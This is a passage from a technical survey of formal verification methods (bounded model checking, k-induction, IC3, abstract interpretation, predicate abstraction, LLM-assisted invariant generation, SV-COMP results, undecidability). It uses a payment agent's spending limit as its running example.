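Some tools limit the number of objects in the system. In Alloy, a modelling language from MIT, an engineer sets a *scope*, such as at most three managers and five invoices, and the tool searches all the ways these objects can relate to one another.

Searches that limit the number of objects miss different errors from searches that limit the number of steps. Suppose a payment system keeps a list of invoices whose approval a manager has revoked, but the list has room for only ten. When an eleventh invoice goes on the list, the first drops off, and the system will pay that first invoice despite the revocation. A search with ten invoices cannot find this error, however many steps it allows. By contrast, the state of the agent with the memory fault contains no objects, so whether a search finds the violation depends on how many steps it allows.

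*Bounded Structural Model Finding with Symbolic Data Constraints* (2026) presents a search method of this kind and proves that it is sound and complete, but only relative to the declared limits. In a few settings, checking up to a certain number of objects is provably enough to rule out violations of any size. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) proves this for a restricted class of programs that convert one structured model into another. If any input to such a program can cause a violation, then so can an input below a computable size. The theorem does not cover programs with unrestricted recursion, or rules about absence, uniqueness or counting, such as "No invoice is ever paid twice".

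### Are most counterexamples small?

Without such a theorem, people often justify a small bound with the *small scope hypothesis*, the idea that most errors show up in small cases. Reinhard and colleagues warn that this intuition has no formal guarantee and can create a false sense of correctness.

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in favour of bounded model checking. They put 89 known memory errors back into four operating systems for small devices and checked the affected parts with CBMC, a bounded model checker for C. They first set every loop limit to 1, then raised it where the search had not reached some of the code. This found 66 of the errors, or 74 percent. Larger limits revealed 8 more, and in 10 cases the computer ran out of memory before finding the error. The checks also exposed 19 previously unknown errors.

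Most of the 89 errors had small counterexamples, but the sample probably makes the hypothesis look better than it is. The errors came from a public database of vulnerabilities, so someone had already found them, and an error that takes a thousand steps to appear is less likely to be in such a database. The errors also all concerned memory, and a spending limit or an approval rule could depend on much longer histories.

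It is also hard to tell from current practice whether engineers choose adequate bounds. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,005 bounded checks in 24 open-source projects. Engineers had set loop limits in 54 percent of them, and 97.2 percent finished within the time and memory available. The high completion rate doesn't show that the limits were high enough, because lowering a limit generally makes a check easier to finish. The median check reached 98 percent of the code in its scope, but the agent with the memory fault shows that a search can reach all the code and still miss the error. Kolyakov and colleagues also found 35 checks with mistakes in the rule itself, which a higher bound would not fix.

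### Bounded checks for AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply bounded model checking to the rules that AI agents must follow. *MANTRA* (2026) uses it to check the tests in a benchmark for such agents. One test might require an agent to check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to an order. An SMT solver looks for short sequences of tool calls that pass the tests but violate a formal model of the rules, or that satisfy the model but fail the tests. This can expose inconsistencies in the benchmark, but it does not verify any agent.

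*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes three checks that a skill must pass before an agent can use it with less human supervision. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task, and it declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a website. In one check, an SMT solver searches for a sequence of up to about 100 tool calls in which something in the outside world changes without a matching approved call in the log. The search allows any call at any step, so the result would hold whichever language model the agent uses.

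The limit of 100 comes from the software that runs the skill. It buffers about that many calls and compares the log with the actual changes each time it empties the buffer. Metere relies on this comparison for longer sessions. The solver would miss a fault that appeared only after 1,000 calls, and the software would have to catch it during use.

Metere's published implementation passes its 53 tests, but it tries every sequence of capabilities one by one instead of using an SMT solver. Metere describes this as feasible for up to 10 capabilities and 8 calls, which is about 214 million sequences. In a worked example, however, Metere reports that Z3 checked a skill with three capabilities for up to 100 calls in a few seconds. The published program would have to try about 10⁶⁰ sequences to do the same, so it could not have produced this result. Metere does not report results for a larger collection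 of skills, so we don't know how many faults the method would find in practice.

The published program also could not check the payment agent's spending limit. It distinguishes calls only by the capability they use, so it treats reserve(1) and reserve(60) as the same call. A formula for an SMT solver could include the amounts, as in the three-step search above.

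## Proving a rule for runs of any length by induction

Induction covers runs of any length by checking single steps from any state that satisfies a chosen statement. If the statement is true at the start and every permitted step preserves it, it is an *inductive invariant* and is true in every reachable state.

### Three solver queries

Let Inv(x) mean that state x satisfies the chosen statement. Start, Step and Bad have the same meaning as in bounded model checking. An engineer gives an SMT solver three formulas:

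| Query | Formula | What "unsatisfiable" proves |
|---|---|---|
| Start query | Start(x) and not Inv(x) | The statement is true at the start |
| Step query | Inv(x) and Step(x, y) and not Inv(y) | Every permitted step preserves it |
| Rule query | Inv(x) and Bad(x) | The statement implies the rule |

If all three queries are unsatisfiable, no run of any length breaks the rule. The start query's result means that the statement is true in every starting state. The step query's result means that no step leads from a state where the statement is true to one where it is false, so the statement stays true however long the run is. The rule query's result means that no state where the statement is true breaks the rule, so the rule holds throughout every run.

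Three finite formulas are enough because x and y are variables that stand for any state. If the engineer uses the rule itself as the statement, the rule query is trivially unsatisfiable, so only the other two need checking.

The hard part is finding a statement that passes all three queries. Brain and colleagues point out that every system preserves the statement "true", which every state satisfies. This statement passes the start and step queries, but it fails the rule query because it excludes no bad states.

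### A true rule that fails the step query

For the correct payment agent, the natural first attempt is to use the rule itself, s ≤ 100, as the statement. It passes the start query because s starts at 0, but it fails the step query. Only commit can change s, and the solver returns the counterexample s = 90 and p = 50, from which commit gives s = 140.

The correct agent can never reach this state, because its guard, s + p + a ≤ 100, would have blocked the reservation. But the step query assumes only that s ≤ 100 before the step, and nothing in it connects p to s. A state like this, which obeys the rule but has a permitted step to a state that breaks it, is a *counterexample to induction*. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) note in *CIll* that if the rule is true, every counterexample to induction must be unreachable. Otherwise, a run could reach it and then break the rule.

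A failed induction proof doesn't show whether the rule is true. The faulty agent, whose guard checks only s + a ≤ 100, has the same commit action, so the solver can return the same counterexample, but for this agent the state is reachable. The agent reserves 90 and commits it, then reserves 10 five times, passing the guard each time because 90 + 10 = 100. The next commit brings s to 140.

### Assuming several good states in a row

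One way to exclude unreachable states is to require a longer stretch of good behaviour before the step. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe this method for hardware. It is now called *k-induction*, and it has two parts:

- The *base case* checks that the first k states of every run obey the rule. This is a bounded search of k − 1 steps.
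- The *step case* checks that whenever k consecutive states obey the rule, every possible next state obeys it too. The first of these states can be any state, reachable or not.

With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. A larger k can succeed where ordinary induction fails. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives an example in which three variables start at x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2, and each step rotates them, so x takes y's value, y takes z's and z takes x's. The rule is x ≠ y. Ordinary induction fails because the solver can choose x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1, which satisfies the rule but leads to x = y = 1. With k = 3, the proof assumes the rule holds in three consecutive states, so all three values must be different. Rotating them can't make any two equal, so the proof succeeds.

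For the payment agent, k-induction fails at every k. The solver can choose a starting state with s = 90, p = 50 and n = 0, from which the agent sends k − 1 messages and then commits. The first k states all have s = 90, and the next has s = 140. A tool that keeps increasing k will never finish, because the base case never finds a violation and the step case never succeeds.

### Requiring all the states to differ

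Sheeran and colleagues add the condition that all states in the step case must be different. This is safe because removing any loops from a run that breaks the rule leaves a run that still breaks it.

The condition makes k-induction complete for finite systems. A counterexample to the step case must contain k + 1 distinct states, so if the system has only N states, no counterexample can exist once k reaches N. By then the base case has covered every reachable state. However, k may have to be very large, and Sheeran and colleagues note that the number of comparisons between states grows with the square of the path's length. A path of 1,000 steps needs about half a million comparisons.

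The condition doesn't help with the payment agent, because each message increases n and so produces a new state. Without n, a proof would succeed at k = 2. A message would then leave the state unchanged, so the solver couldn't use a message as a step. No other action leads from a state that obeys the rule to one where s ≤ 100 but s + p > 100, since reserve's guard prevents this and the other two actions set p to 0.

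de Moura, Rueß and Sorea (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking and Induction*, give an even simpler system that defeats the condition. An integer x starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, and the rule is x ≠ 3. The rule is true because x is always even. But for k = 4, the solver can start at −5 and continue through −3, −1 and 1 to 3. For a larger k, it starts further back. An infinite system can have arbitrarily long sequences of different states, so there may be no k at which the solver runs out of counterexamples.

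de Moura and colleagues also allow a broader definition of repetition, which treats two states as the same if the system can do the same things from both, as far as the rule is concerned. Payment-agent states that differ only in n qualify, so this restores the proof at k = 2. It doesn't help with x ≠ 3, where the numbers leading up to 3 all differ in how many steps remain before the violation.

### Adding the missing fact

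The more common repair is to add a fact about the reachable states. The fact has to exclude every state from which a commit would overspend, as s + p ≤ 100 does. Excluding only the state with s = 90 and p = 50 would not help, because the solver could return s = 91 and p = 50 instead.

The new statement is "s ≤ 100 and s + p ≤ 100". It is true at the start, when s and p are both 0, and it implies the rule because it contains it. We can check the step query by hand, one action at a time:

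| Action | New value of s | New value of s + p | Why both are at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reserve(a) | s | s + p + a | s was at most 100, and the guard requires s + p + a ≤ 100 |
| commit | s + p | s + p | s + p was at most 100 |
| cancel | s | s | s was at most 100 |
| message | s | s + p | Neither value changes |

The statement is an inductive invariant, so the agent never spends more than 100 in a run of any length.

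Neither half of the statement can be proved by induction without the other. We have seen that s ≤ 100 fails on its own because of commit. The bound s + p ≤ 100 also fails on its own, because without s ≤ 100 the solver can choose s = 150 and p = −50, and a cancel then leaves s + p = 150. The agent never has a negative p, but the query doesn't include that fact.

With the faulty guard, the check fails at reserve, where the programmer made the mistake, and the solver can return the earlier example of a second reservation of 60. The check also finds the memory fault from the previous section, where the guard stops working after 1,000 messages. A bounded search needed 1,003 steps to expose this fault, but the step query needs only one because the solver can set n = 1,000. The query would be no harder if the fault appeared after a million messages.

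Engineers can also combine added facts with a larger k. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (Beyer, Dangl and Wendler, 2015) describes a program that cycles through phases 1 to 4, adding 1 to x1 in phase 1 and 1 to x2 in phase 2. The rule is that x1 = x2 whenever the program returns to phase 1. On its own, k-induction fails for every k, because the solver can start in phase −k with x1 and x2 unequal. If the engineer adds the fact that the phase is at least 1, the proof succeeds at k = 4.

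Ordinary induction would need a much more detailed statement: the phase is between 1 and 4, x1 = x2 + 1 in phase 2, and x1 = x2 in every other phase. Programmers rarely write down either kind of fact, so verification tools try to find such facts automatically.

### Why the proof can ignore the model

The payment agent's proof holds for any language model because the amount a is a free variable in the step query, which is how de Moura and colleagues represent any input from outside a system. The solver searches for an integer value of a that passes the guard and breaks the invariant, and finds none. The query also leaves the choice of next action open.

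The result therefore covers even a badly trained model, or one following instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. The developers can also retrain or replace the model without repeating the proof.

This works only if every action that affects s or p has passed the step query. Suppose the developers add an action pay_now(a), which checks that s + a ≤ 100 and then adds a to s immediately. It never pushes s above 100 by itself. But if s = 0 and p = 60, pay_now(60) leaves s = 60 and p = 60, and the next commit brings s to 120. The step query rejects the new action. The developers don't need to recheck the original four, because the query checks each action separately.

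Ignoring the model also makes some rules impossible to prove. Suppose the agent must never reserve more than the invoice amount, but no guard checks this. The solver can then set a = 100 for an invoice of 20, even if the model would never output that value. The developers would have to add a guard or analyse the model itself.

### What experiments found

In 2003, de Moura and colleagues tested k-induction on seven systems with unbounded state, including a railway crossing controller and a water tank monitor. It succeeded on five without added facts, with k between 1 and 6. The other two were protocols for sharing a resource between processes, and k-induction alone failed on them for every k. After the tool added facts derived from its failed attempts, it succeeded on both, at k = 3 and k = 2, in about 0.2 seconds each.

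In the largest of these experiments, Beyer and colleagues ran several versions of k-induction on 2,814 C programs from a 2015 competition, 742 of which contained a known violation. The competition gives different numbers of points for proofs and for violations found, so we can work out the number of proofs from the published scores.

| What the tool added to the step case | Correct results | Proofs among them | Wrong proofs |
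|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,036 | 617 | 2 |
| Facts generated once | 1,849 to 1,893 | 1,404 to 1,448 | 1 or 2 |
| Facts refined during the search | 1,981 | 1,537 | 1 |
| An unsound shortcut | 1,827 | 1,581 | 263 |

Refined facts raised the share of safe programs with a proof from 30 to 74 percent. They also reduced the total computing time from 400 to 170 hours, because fewer attempts reached the time limit. K-induction produced 617 proofs without added facts, so the conference version of this work, *Boosting k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants*, exaggerates when it claims that the method works for software only with such facts.

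The shortcut came from the bounded model checker ESBMC. In the step case, only the variables in a loop's exit condition could take arbitrary values, and the others kept their starting values. This excludes reachable states as well as unreachable ones, so a tool should add a fact only if it has proved it. If a tool assumed that p = 0 before every step of the payment agent, commit would look harmless, and even the agent with the faulty guard would pass at k = 1. In the experiment, 263 of the 742 faulty programs passed verification with the shortcut.

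Two smaller studies from 2015 found less benefit. In one, Brain and colleagues tested 143 programs with loops and got 49 proofs from k-induction alone and 52 with added facts. Their tool mostly used a range for each variable, which cannot express a relationship such as s + p ≤ 100.

Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015) reported mixed results in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants*. On 142 programs with loops, their tool with added facts scored 140 points, while two tools without them scored 105 and 101. On 34 programs for embedded devices, their tool scored 34, while the other two scored 36 and 54. Rocha and colleagues attribute the low score partly to failures in generating the added facts. Because they compared different tools, the scores don't isolate the effect of those facts.

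Missing invariants are still an obstacle. Su and colleagues report that every tool in a 2025 hardware verification competition failed to solve the same 46 problems. Their own system uses a language model to suggest invariants, which a conventional checker must then prove.

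## Finding invariants automatically

We found the payment agent's missing fact, s + p ≤ 100, by looking at its guard. Invariants for larger programs are rarely that easy to find. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows one that joins 75 conditions and is 3,084 characters long. UAutomizer, a verification tool from the University of Freiburg, generated it automatically.

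Invariant-finding tools take a description of the starting states, the permitted steps and the rule. If they succeed, they return either an inductive invariant that proves the rule holds or a run that breaks it. No method can find an invariant for every safe system, so sometimes they return neither.

### IC3: working backwards from violations

*IC3*, also called *property-directed reachability*, looks for states from which the system could break the rule and tries to show that the system can't reach them. Aaron Bradley published it in 2011 for hardware. The algorithm keeps a list of statements F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, where Fᵢ is true in every state the system can reach within i steps. F₀ describes the starting states, and each later statement begins as the rule itself.

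For the payment agent, IC3 can proceed as follows:

1. The solver searches for a state that satisfies F₁, which so far is just s ≤ 100, and from which one step breaks the rule. It returns s = 90 and p = 50, the state that defeated ordinary induction.
2. IC3 generalises this state to a region. Only commit can push s above 100, and it does so exactly when s + p > 100.
3. The solver checks whether one step from the start can enter this region. It can't, because the guard limits the first reservation to 100. IC3 adds the *lemma* s + p ≤ 100 to F₁.
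4. No state that satisfies F₁ can now break the rule in one step, so IC3 moves on to F₂. The solver confirms that every step from a state satisfying F₁ preserves the lemma, and IC3 adds the lemma to F₂ as well.
5. F₁ and F₂ are now identical, so every step preserves this statement and it is an inductive invariant.

In *Model checking* (2019), IC3 likewise finishes when two successive statements are identical or when it finds a counterexample. With the faulty guard, which checks only s + a ≤ 100, step 4 fails because F₁ allows s = 0 and p = 60, and a second reservation of 60 from that state breaks the lemma. The agent can reach that state from the start, so IC3 returns the run that reserves 60 twice and commits.

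A lemma doesn't have to be inductive by itself. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu et al., 2026) describes this kind of proof as a sequence of lemmas, each of which may rely on the earlier ones. For the payment agent, one such sequence is p ≥ 0, then s + p ≤ 100. Every action preserves the first lemma. The second then holds too, because cancelling a nonnegative reservation can't increase s + p. Together they imply the rule, and a tool can find them one at a time.

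In hardware, a state is a list of bits. IC3 generalises a state by dropping the bits that don't matter, and only finitely many lemmas are possible. With integers, excluding bad states one at a time could go on forever, so IC3 needs a way to generalise from one state to a whole region of states.

The choice of region also matters. After one step s is still 0, so the lemma s < 90 would pass the check in step 3 and exclude the same bad state. But this lemma becomes false after larger payments, so IC3 could not carry it over to F₂ and would have to find another lemma.

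With infinitely many states, the search may never end. In the earlier system, x starts at 0, increases by 2 at each step and must never equal 3. The values 1, −1, −3 and so on lead to 3, so IC3 runs forever if it excludes them one at a time. If it generalises from −1 and excludes all negative numbers, it finishes with x ≥ 0, x ≠ 1 and x ≠ 3. But if the rule were x ≠ 1,000,001, the same approach would need about half a million lemmas, although the single fact "x is even" would be enough.

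### Horn clauses as a common input format

The three induction queries require an engineer to supply the statement Inv. *Constrained Horn clauses* express the same conditions with Inv left unknown, and the solver has to find a formula for it. For the payment agent, leaving out n, the clauses are:

| Source | Clause |
|---|---|
| Start | if s = 0 and p = 0, then Inv(s, p) |
| reserve(a) | if Inv(s, p) and a ≥ 1 and s + p + a ≤ 100, then Inv(s, p + a) |
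| commit | if Inv(s, p), then Inv(s + p, 0) |
| cancel | if Inv(s, p), then Inv(s, 0) |
| Rule | if Inv(s, p) and s > 100, then false |

The formula "s ≤ 100 and s + p ≤ 100" makes all five clauses true, so it is a solution and proves the rule. With the faulty guard, the clauses have no solution because "false" can be derived from them. The chain of clauses that derives it is the overspending run.

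The Horn clause format separates the programming language from the search for invariants. A tool translates C or Java into clauses, and any Horn solver can then work on them. If a program has several procedures, the clauses contain one unknown for each, and a recursive procedure's unknown appears on both sides of a clause.

Spacer, the main Horn solver in Z3, extends IC3 to integers, real numbers and arrays. It turns one bad state into a region by using how the solver's counterexample breaks the rule. In step 1 above, the action was commit, so the new amount spent is s′ = s + p. Substituting this into the violation s′ > 100 gives s + p > 100. Spacer considers only the case used in the counterexample, which takes less computation than working out every case. Spacer can still run forever on clauses that have a solution.

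### Abstract interpretation: running a program on sets of states

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, applies a program's steps to whole sets of states. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses only sets with a simple shape. It begins with a set containing the starting states, then repeatedly applies every step and enlarges the set to include the results. When the set stops growing, it contains every reachable state, and if none of its states breaks the rule, the rule holds.

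The simplest shape is an interval for each variable. For the payment agent, the intervals grow like this:

| Round | s | p | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 200 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 300 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 4 |

Because separate intervals lose the connection between s and p, round 3 allows s = 200. The upper limit of s then increases by 100 every round and the limit of n by 1, so the calculation never ends.

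When a limit keeps growing, *widening* replaces it with infinity, which forces the analysis to end. This loses nothing for n, because the agent can send any number of messages. For s, it leaves only the fact that s is at least 0. The tool then reports a possible violation, but this is a false alarm, and the tool can't provide a run that breaks the rule because none exists.

*Convex polyhedra* keep the connection between s and p because they are sets described by linear inequalities, which can involve several variables. After one round, the set is the line segment where s = 0 and p is between 0 and 100. In round 2, a commit can move any amount from p to s, which adds the line segment where p = 0 and s is between 0 and 100. The smallest polyhedron that contains both segments is the triangle s ≥ 0, p ≥ 0, s + p ≤ 100. No action leads out of this triangle, so the calculation stops without widening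 and proves the rule.

Computing with polyhedra can take a lot of time and memory as the number of variables grows, and polyhedra can't express some facts. In the system where x increases by 2, any convex set that contains 2 and 4 also contains 3, so polyhedra can't prove that x never equals 3.

### Predicate abstraction and its refinement loop

*Predicate abstraction* keeps track only of whether certain statements, called *predicates*, are true. With k predicates there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false, so a computer can search them all, even if the original system has infinitely many states. If the predicates leave out something important, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, or CEGAR, adds more. The payment agent needs one refinement:

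1. The tool begins with a single predicate, A: s ≤ 100. Because the solver finds that commit can lead from s = 90 and p = 50 to s = 140, the simplified system has a step from "A is true" to "A is false".
2. A search of the simplified system finds a violation in which the agent starts and immediately commits.
3. The solver tries this run on the real agent. Both s and p are 0 at the start, so commit leaves s at 0. The counterexample is *spurious*, meaning that it exists only in the simplified system.
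4. The tool works out what would have made the run possible. A commit exceeds the limit only if s + p > 100, so it adds a second predicate, B: s + p ≤ 100.
5. In the new simplified system, both predicates are true at the start and every action keeps them true. The search finds no violation, and "A and B" is an inductive invariant.

With the faulty guard, the loop excludes any shorter spurious runs and then reaches the run with two reservations and a commit. The solver confirms that the real agent can execute that run, so the tool reports it.

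The loop can run forever if it chooses predicates so specific that each one rules out only one more run. For example, the predicate p = 0 also rules out the first run, but the next spurious counterexample would reserve an amount before committing, and the tool would need another predicate to exclude it.

*Interpolation* is one way to choose better predicates. Once the solver proves that a run can't violate the rule, we can cut the run at some point and look for a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts a violation in the second part, and mentions only variables that both parts share. For a run that reserves a and then commits, a cut between the two actions can give s + p ≤ 100. It could also give "s = 0 and p ≤ 100", which is true at that point but not after a payment, so interpolation doesn't guarantee an inductive invariant. Pinto and colleagues note that Kenneth McMillan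 used this idea in 2003 to obtain invariants from the proofs a solver produces during bounded model checking.

Tools often combine these methods. *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (2013) runs IC3 on the truth values of predicates, so it needs suitable predicates but no special method for generalising states in each kind of arithmetic.

### Language models that propose invariants

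A person who reads the payment agent's code might guess s + p ≤ 100 immediately, and a language model often can too. The guess doesn't need to be reliable if a sound tool checks it. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) runs two checks in parallel. One determines whether the proposed fact is true in every run, and the other whether the rule holds assuming that fact. The rule is proved only if both succeed.

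| Proposed fact | Is it always true? | Would it prove the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | No | Yes | Discarded |
| s ≥ 0 | Yes | No | True but no help |
| s ≤ 100 | The same question as before | Yes | Nothing gained |
| s + p ≤ 100 | Yes | Yes | Proof |

The first row shows why both checks are necessary. As we saw with k-induction, assuming p = 0 would let even the faulty agent pass. The first check rejects this proposal, so the mistake wastes some time but can't produce a wrong proof. Any violation the second check finds is real, even if the proposal is false, because an assumption can remove runs but not add them.

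This guarantee assumes that the verifier is sound and that the proposal doesn't change the program. In C, "p == 0" tests whether p is 0, but "p = 0" sets it to 0. Wei and colleagues therefore reject any proposal that contains an assignment.

Language models can also help with k-induction. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the bounded model checker of the same name, describes a system in which a language model proposes facts and an SMT solver checks whether they are inductive. The tool adds the valid ones to the step case and sends the others back to the language model for another attempt.

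These systems do very well on short programs. Fan and colleagues' tool uses a language model to generate small facts, combines them into lemmas and checks each lemma with a solver. If the model's facts aren't enough, a conventional learning program looks for the rest. The tool solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic. The best earlier method with a language model solved 311, the best method without one solved 263, and the language model alone solved 195. Fan and colleagues report that the tool also solved 47 of 50 problems with nonlinear arithmetic, compared with 38 for the next best tool.

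*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) pairs reasoning models with Z3 and reports a perfect score on Code2Inv, an older benchmark. The system that introduced the benchmark solved 92 of its 133 problems, but comparing against that result overstates the improvement, because Fan and colleagues found that a learning program without a language model could solve 128 of the 133 in their slightly corrected version.

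Wei and colleagues tested nine models on longer programs, which are harder. Their 866 problems came from a software verification competition and averaged 52 lines, compared with 18 in the set that supplied most of Fan and colleagues' linear problems. GPT-5.2 performed best, and UAutomizer verified 710 of its proposed invariants. However, these proposals helped UAutomizer solve only 21 problems that it couldn't solve by itself within 60 seconds, and only 1 when the limit was 500 seconds. With eight proposals per problem, those numbers rose to 25 and 3.

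Most of the unhelpful proposals were correct. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the checks ran out of time and found that only 7 proposals were incorrect, while 23 repeated the original rule exactly or almost exactly and 9 were trivial facts such as simple bounds. The repeats and trivial facts correspond to the second and third rows of the table above. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) found that models often need many attempts to produce one correct invariant.

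Pinto and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 123 problems that take UAutomizer more than 15 seconds. It proposed a correct invariant in 72 percent of cases and made verification faster in 37 percent. UAutomizer had run out of time on 20 of these problems, and GPT-5.2's proposals solved 2 or 3 of them per attempt. So language models currently help more with speed than with problems that conventional tools can't solve. But on a separate set of problems that UAutomizer couldn't solve in ten minutes, Wei and colleagues' system solved 24. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.2.

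Training can make small models more competitive. Pinto and colleagues had a language model simplify thousands of invariants generated by UAutomizer, kept the versions that UAutomizer could verify, and trained smaller models on them. In one example, x starts at 0 and increases by 3 while y starts at 100 and decreases by 5. UAutomizer's invariant lists 21 cases, although 5x + 3y = 300 is enough. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 23 to 44 percent correct on the hard problems. When UAutomizer ran alongside a trained model with 14 billion parameters and the faster result counted, the average verification time fell from 193 to about 163 seconds, the same as with GPT-5.2.

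### Results from the 2026 software verification competition

The annual competition SV-COMP gives the broadest comparison of automatic tools. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the competition tested 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. Each attempt could use at most 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

The category closest to our question is reachability, where a tool must determine whether a program can ever call a particular error function. The payment agent would fit this category if its program called the error function whenever s exceeded 100. SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) lists 14,375 tasks in this category, 11,308 with safe programs and 3,067 with unsafe ones.

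| Place | Tool | Tasks solved | Correct but unconfirmed | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 365 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | ESBMC-kind | 7,273 (51%) | 2,456 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Symbiotic | 4,080 (28%) | 207 | 1 | 0 |

CPAchecker, which combines more than a dozen techniques, won with 12,866 of a possible 23,331 points and left over 40 percent of the tasks without a confirmed answer. VeriAbsL, an older tool, scored 14,404 but was not eligible for a place because no team actively supports it.

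Wrong answers were very rare, partly because they are heavily penalized. A correct proof earns 2 points, while a wrong proof loses 32 and a false alarm loses 16. As in the solver competition, teams can test their tools on the public tasks beforehand, so the tools may make more mistakes on unfamiliar programs. The overall winner, UAutomizer, gave 3 wrong proofs and 7 false alarms across all C categories.

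Abstract interpretation was fast. Goblint, which relies on it, proved 10,364 programs safe across all the C categories in 24 hours of processor time. UAutomizer proved 11,686 safe but took 200 hours. Goblint earned no points for finding violations. This is the weakness we saw with intervals, since a failed calculation doesn't show whether the program is unsafe.

In most reachability tasks, a verifier must support its answer with a *witness*, a file that a separate program called a *validator* can check. The witness describes the run if the answer is a violation, and contains invariants if it is a proof, such as s + p ≤ 100 for the payment agent, so the validator can check them without having to find them. If no validator confirms the witness, the verifier gets no points, and a correct answer goes in the "unconfirmed" column. ESBMC-kind gave more correct answers than CPAchecker, 9,729 compared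 with 8,418, but validators couldn't confirm a quarter of ESBMC-kind's.

The current format doesn't support witnesses for safe programs in the subcategories for arrays, floating-point numbers and dynamically allocated memory, which make up about one reachability task in seven, so proofs there count without confirmation. Validators can also make mistakes. Beyer and Strejček report that the best validator for reachability proofs, MetaVal, gave correct verdicts on 38,102 witnesses but accepted 17 that it should have rejected. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the organisers often decide whether a witness is correct by majority vote among the validators.

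## What no checker can decide, and which infinite systems can be decided

No tool can decide for every program whether it obeys a safety rule, though better tools may eventually solve all the competition tasks that current verifiers leave open.

### A rule that depends on whether a computation halts

A computation *halts* if it finishes after some number of steps. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. The proof supposes that such a method exists and derives a contradiction:

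1. Write a program G that takes the code of any program x and uses the method to find out whether x halts when its input is its own code.
2. If the answer is yes, G loops forever. If the answer is no, G halts.
3. Run G on its own code. If the method answers that G halts, G loops forever. If the method answers that G loops forever, G halts.

The method is wrong about G either way, so it can't exist.

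To apply this to a safety rule, take any computation M and build an agent that runs M without spending anything, then spends 101 if M halts. This agent obeys the limit s ≤ 100 exactly when M never halts.

Now suppose a sound checker could eventually prove every safe program safe, even if it ran forever on some unsafe ones. We could run the checker on this agent and run M at the same time. If M halts, we would see it halt, and if M never halts, the agent is safe and the checker would eventually prove it. Either way, we would learn whether M halts. No method can decide this for every M, so no sound checker is complete for all programs, however much time it has.

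Confirming a violation of a safety rule is easier than confirming safety, because a violation occurs after finitely many steps. A search that raises its step bound k through 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually finds it, provided the solver can decide each formula. If the program is safe, the search goes on forever, and we can never tell from it whether a violation is still to come.

Suppose the payment agent's guard, which stopped working after 1,000 messages in an earlier example, instead stops working whenever n is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, says that no such number exists, so the agent obeys its limit if and only if the conjecture is true. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a similar program and cites a search that found no such number below 4 × 10¹⁸. A bounded search would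 have to go beyond that to find a violation, if one exists.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends Turing's result to other questions about what a program computes. No method can answer such a question for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

### Two counters are enough

These proofs need very little of what a programming language offers. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that two nonnegative integers are enough, if the program can add 1 to either, subtract 1 from either, and jump to a different instruction when one of them is 0. Such a *two-counter machine* can carry out any computation:

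1. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At any moment only finitely many cells are in use, so one integer can store the binary digits to the left of the current position and another can store those to the right. Moving along the tape doubles one integer and halves the other, apart from a digit that passes between them.
2. A third counter makes doubling possible. The program repeatedly subtracts 1 from x and adds 2 to the third counter until x is 0, then moves the result back. Halving works similarly.
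3. A single integer, 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, can store all three counters a, b and c. For a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, it is 12. Adding 1 to b multiplies it by 3, which gives 36, and b is 0 exactly when the integer is not divisible by 3. The machine's other counter holds intermediate results during these multiplications and divisions.

The test for zero is essential because the program uses it to determine when to stop each loop. The payment agent has three integers, but its guard limits s and p, and no guard depends on n. If its guards could test two unlimited counters for zero, no checker could handle every agent of that kind.

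Minsky's result also limits the search for invariants. Linear integer arithmetic can describe each step of a two-counter machine, so a solver can always decide the three induction queries for a statement in the same language. If every safe machine had an inductive invariant in linear integer arithmetic, a program could try every statement in turn until one worked. It could then prove every safe machine safe, which is impossible. So some safe machines have no such invariant.

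### Rulebooks for programs that AI writes

Pérez-Acle's preprint applies these ideas to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether to allow each program before it runs. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Each decision needs a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a program that breaks a safety rule, the certificate can be the number of steps the program takes to break it.

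The preprint compares three requirements. Safety means the program never performs a forbidden operation. Confidentiality means its published output is the same whichever of two values a secret has. Response means it eventually answers every request.

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
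| Response | No | No |
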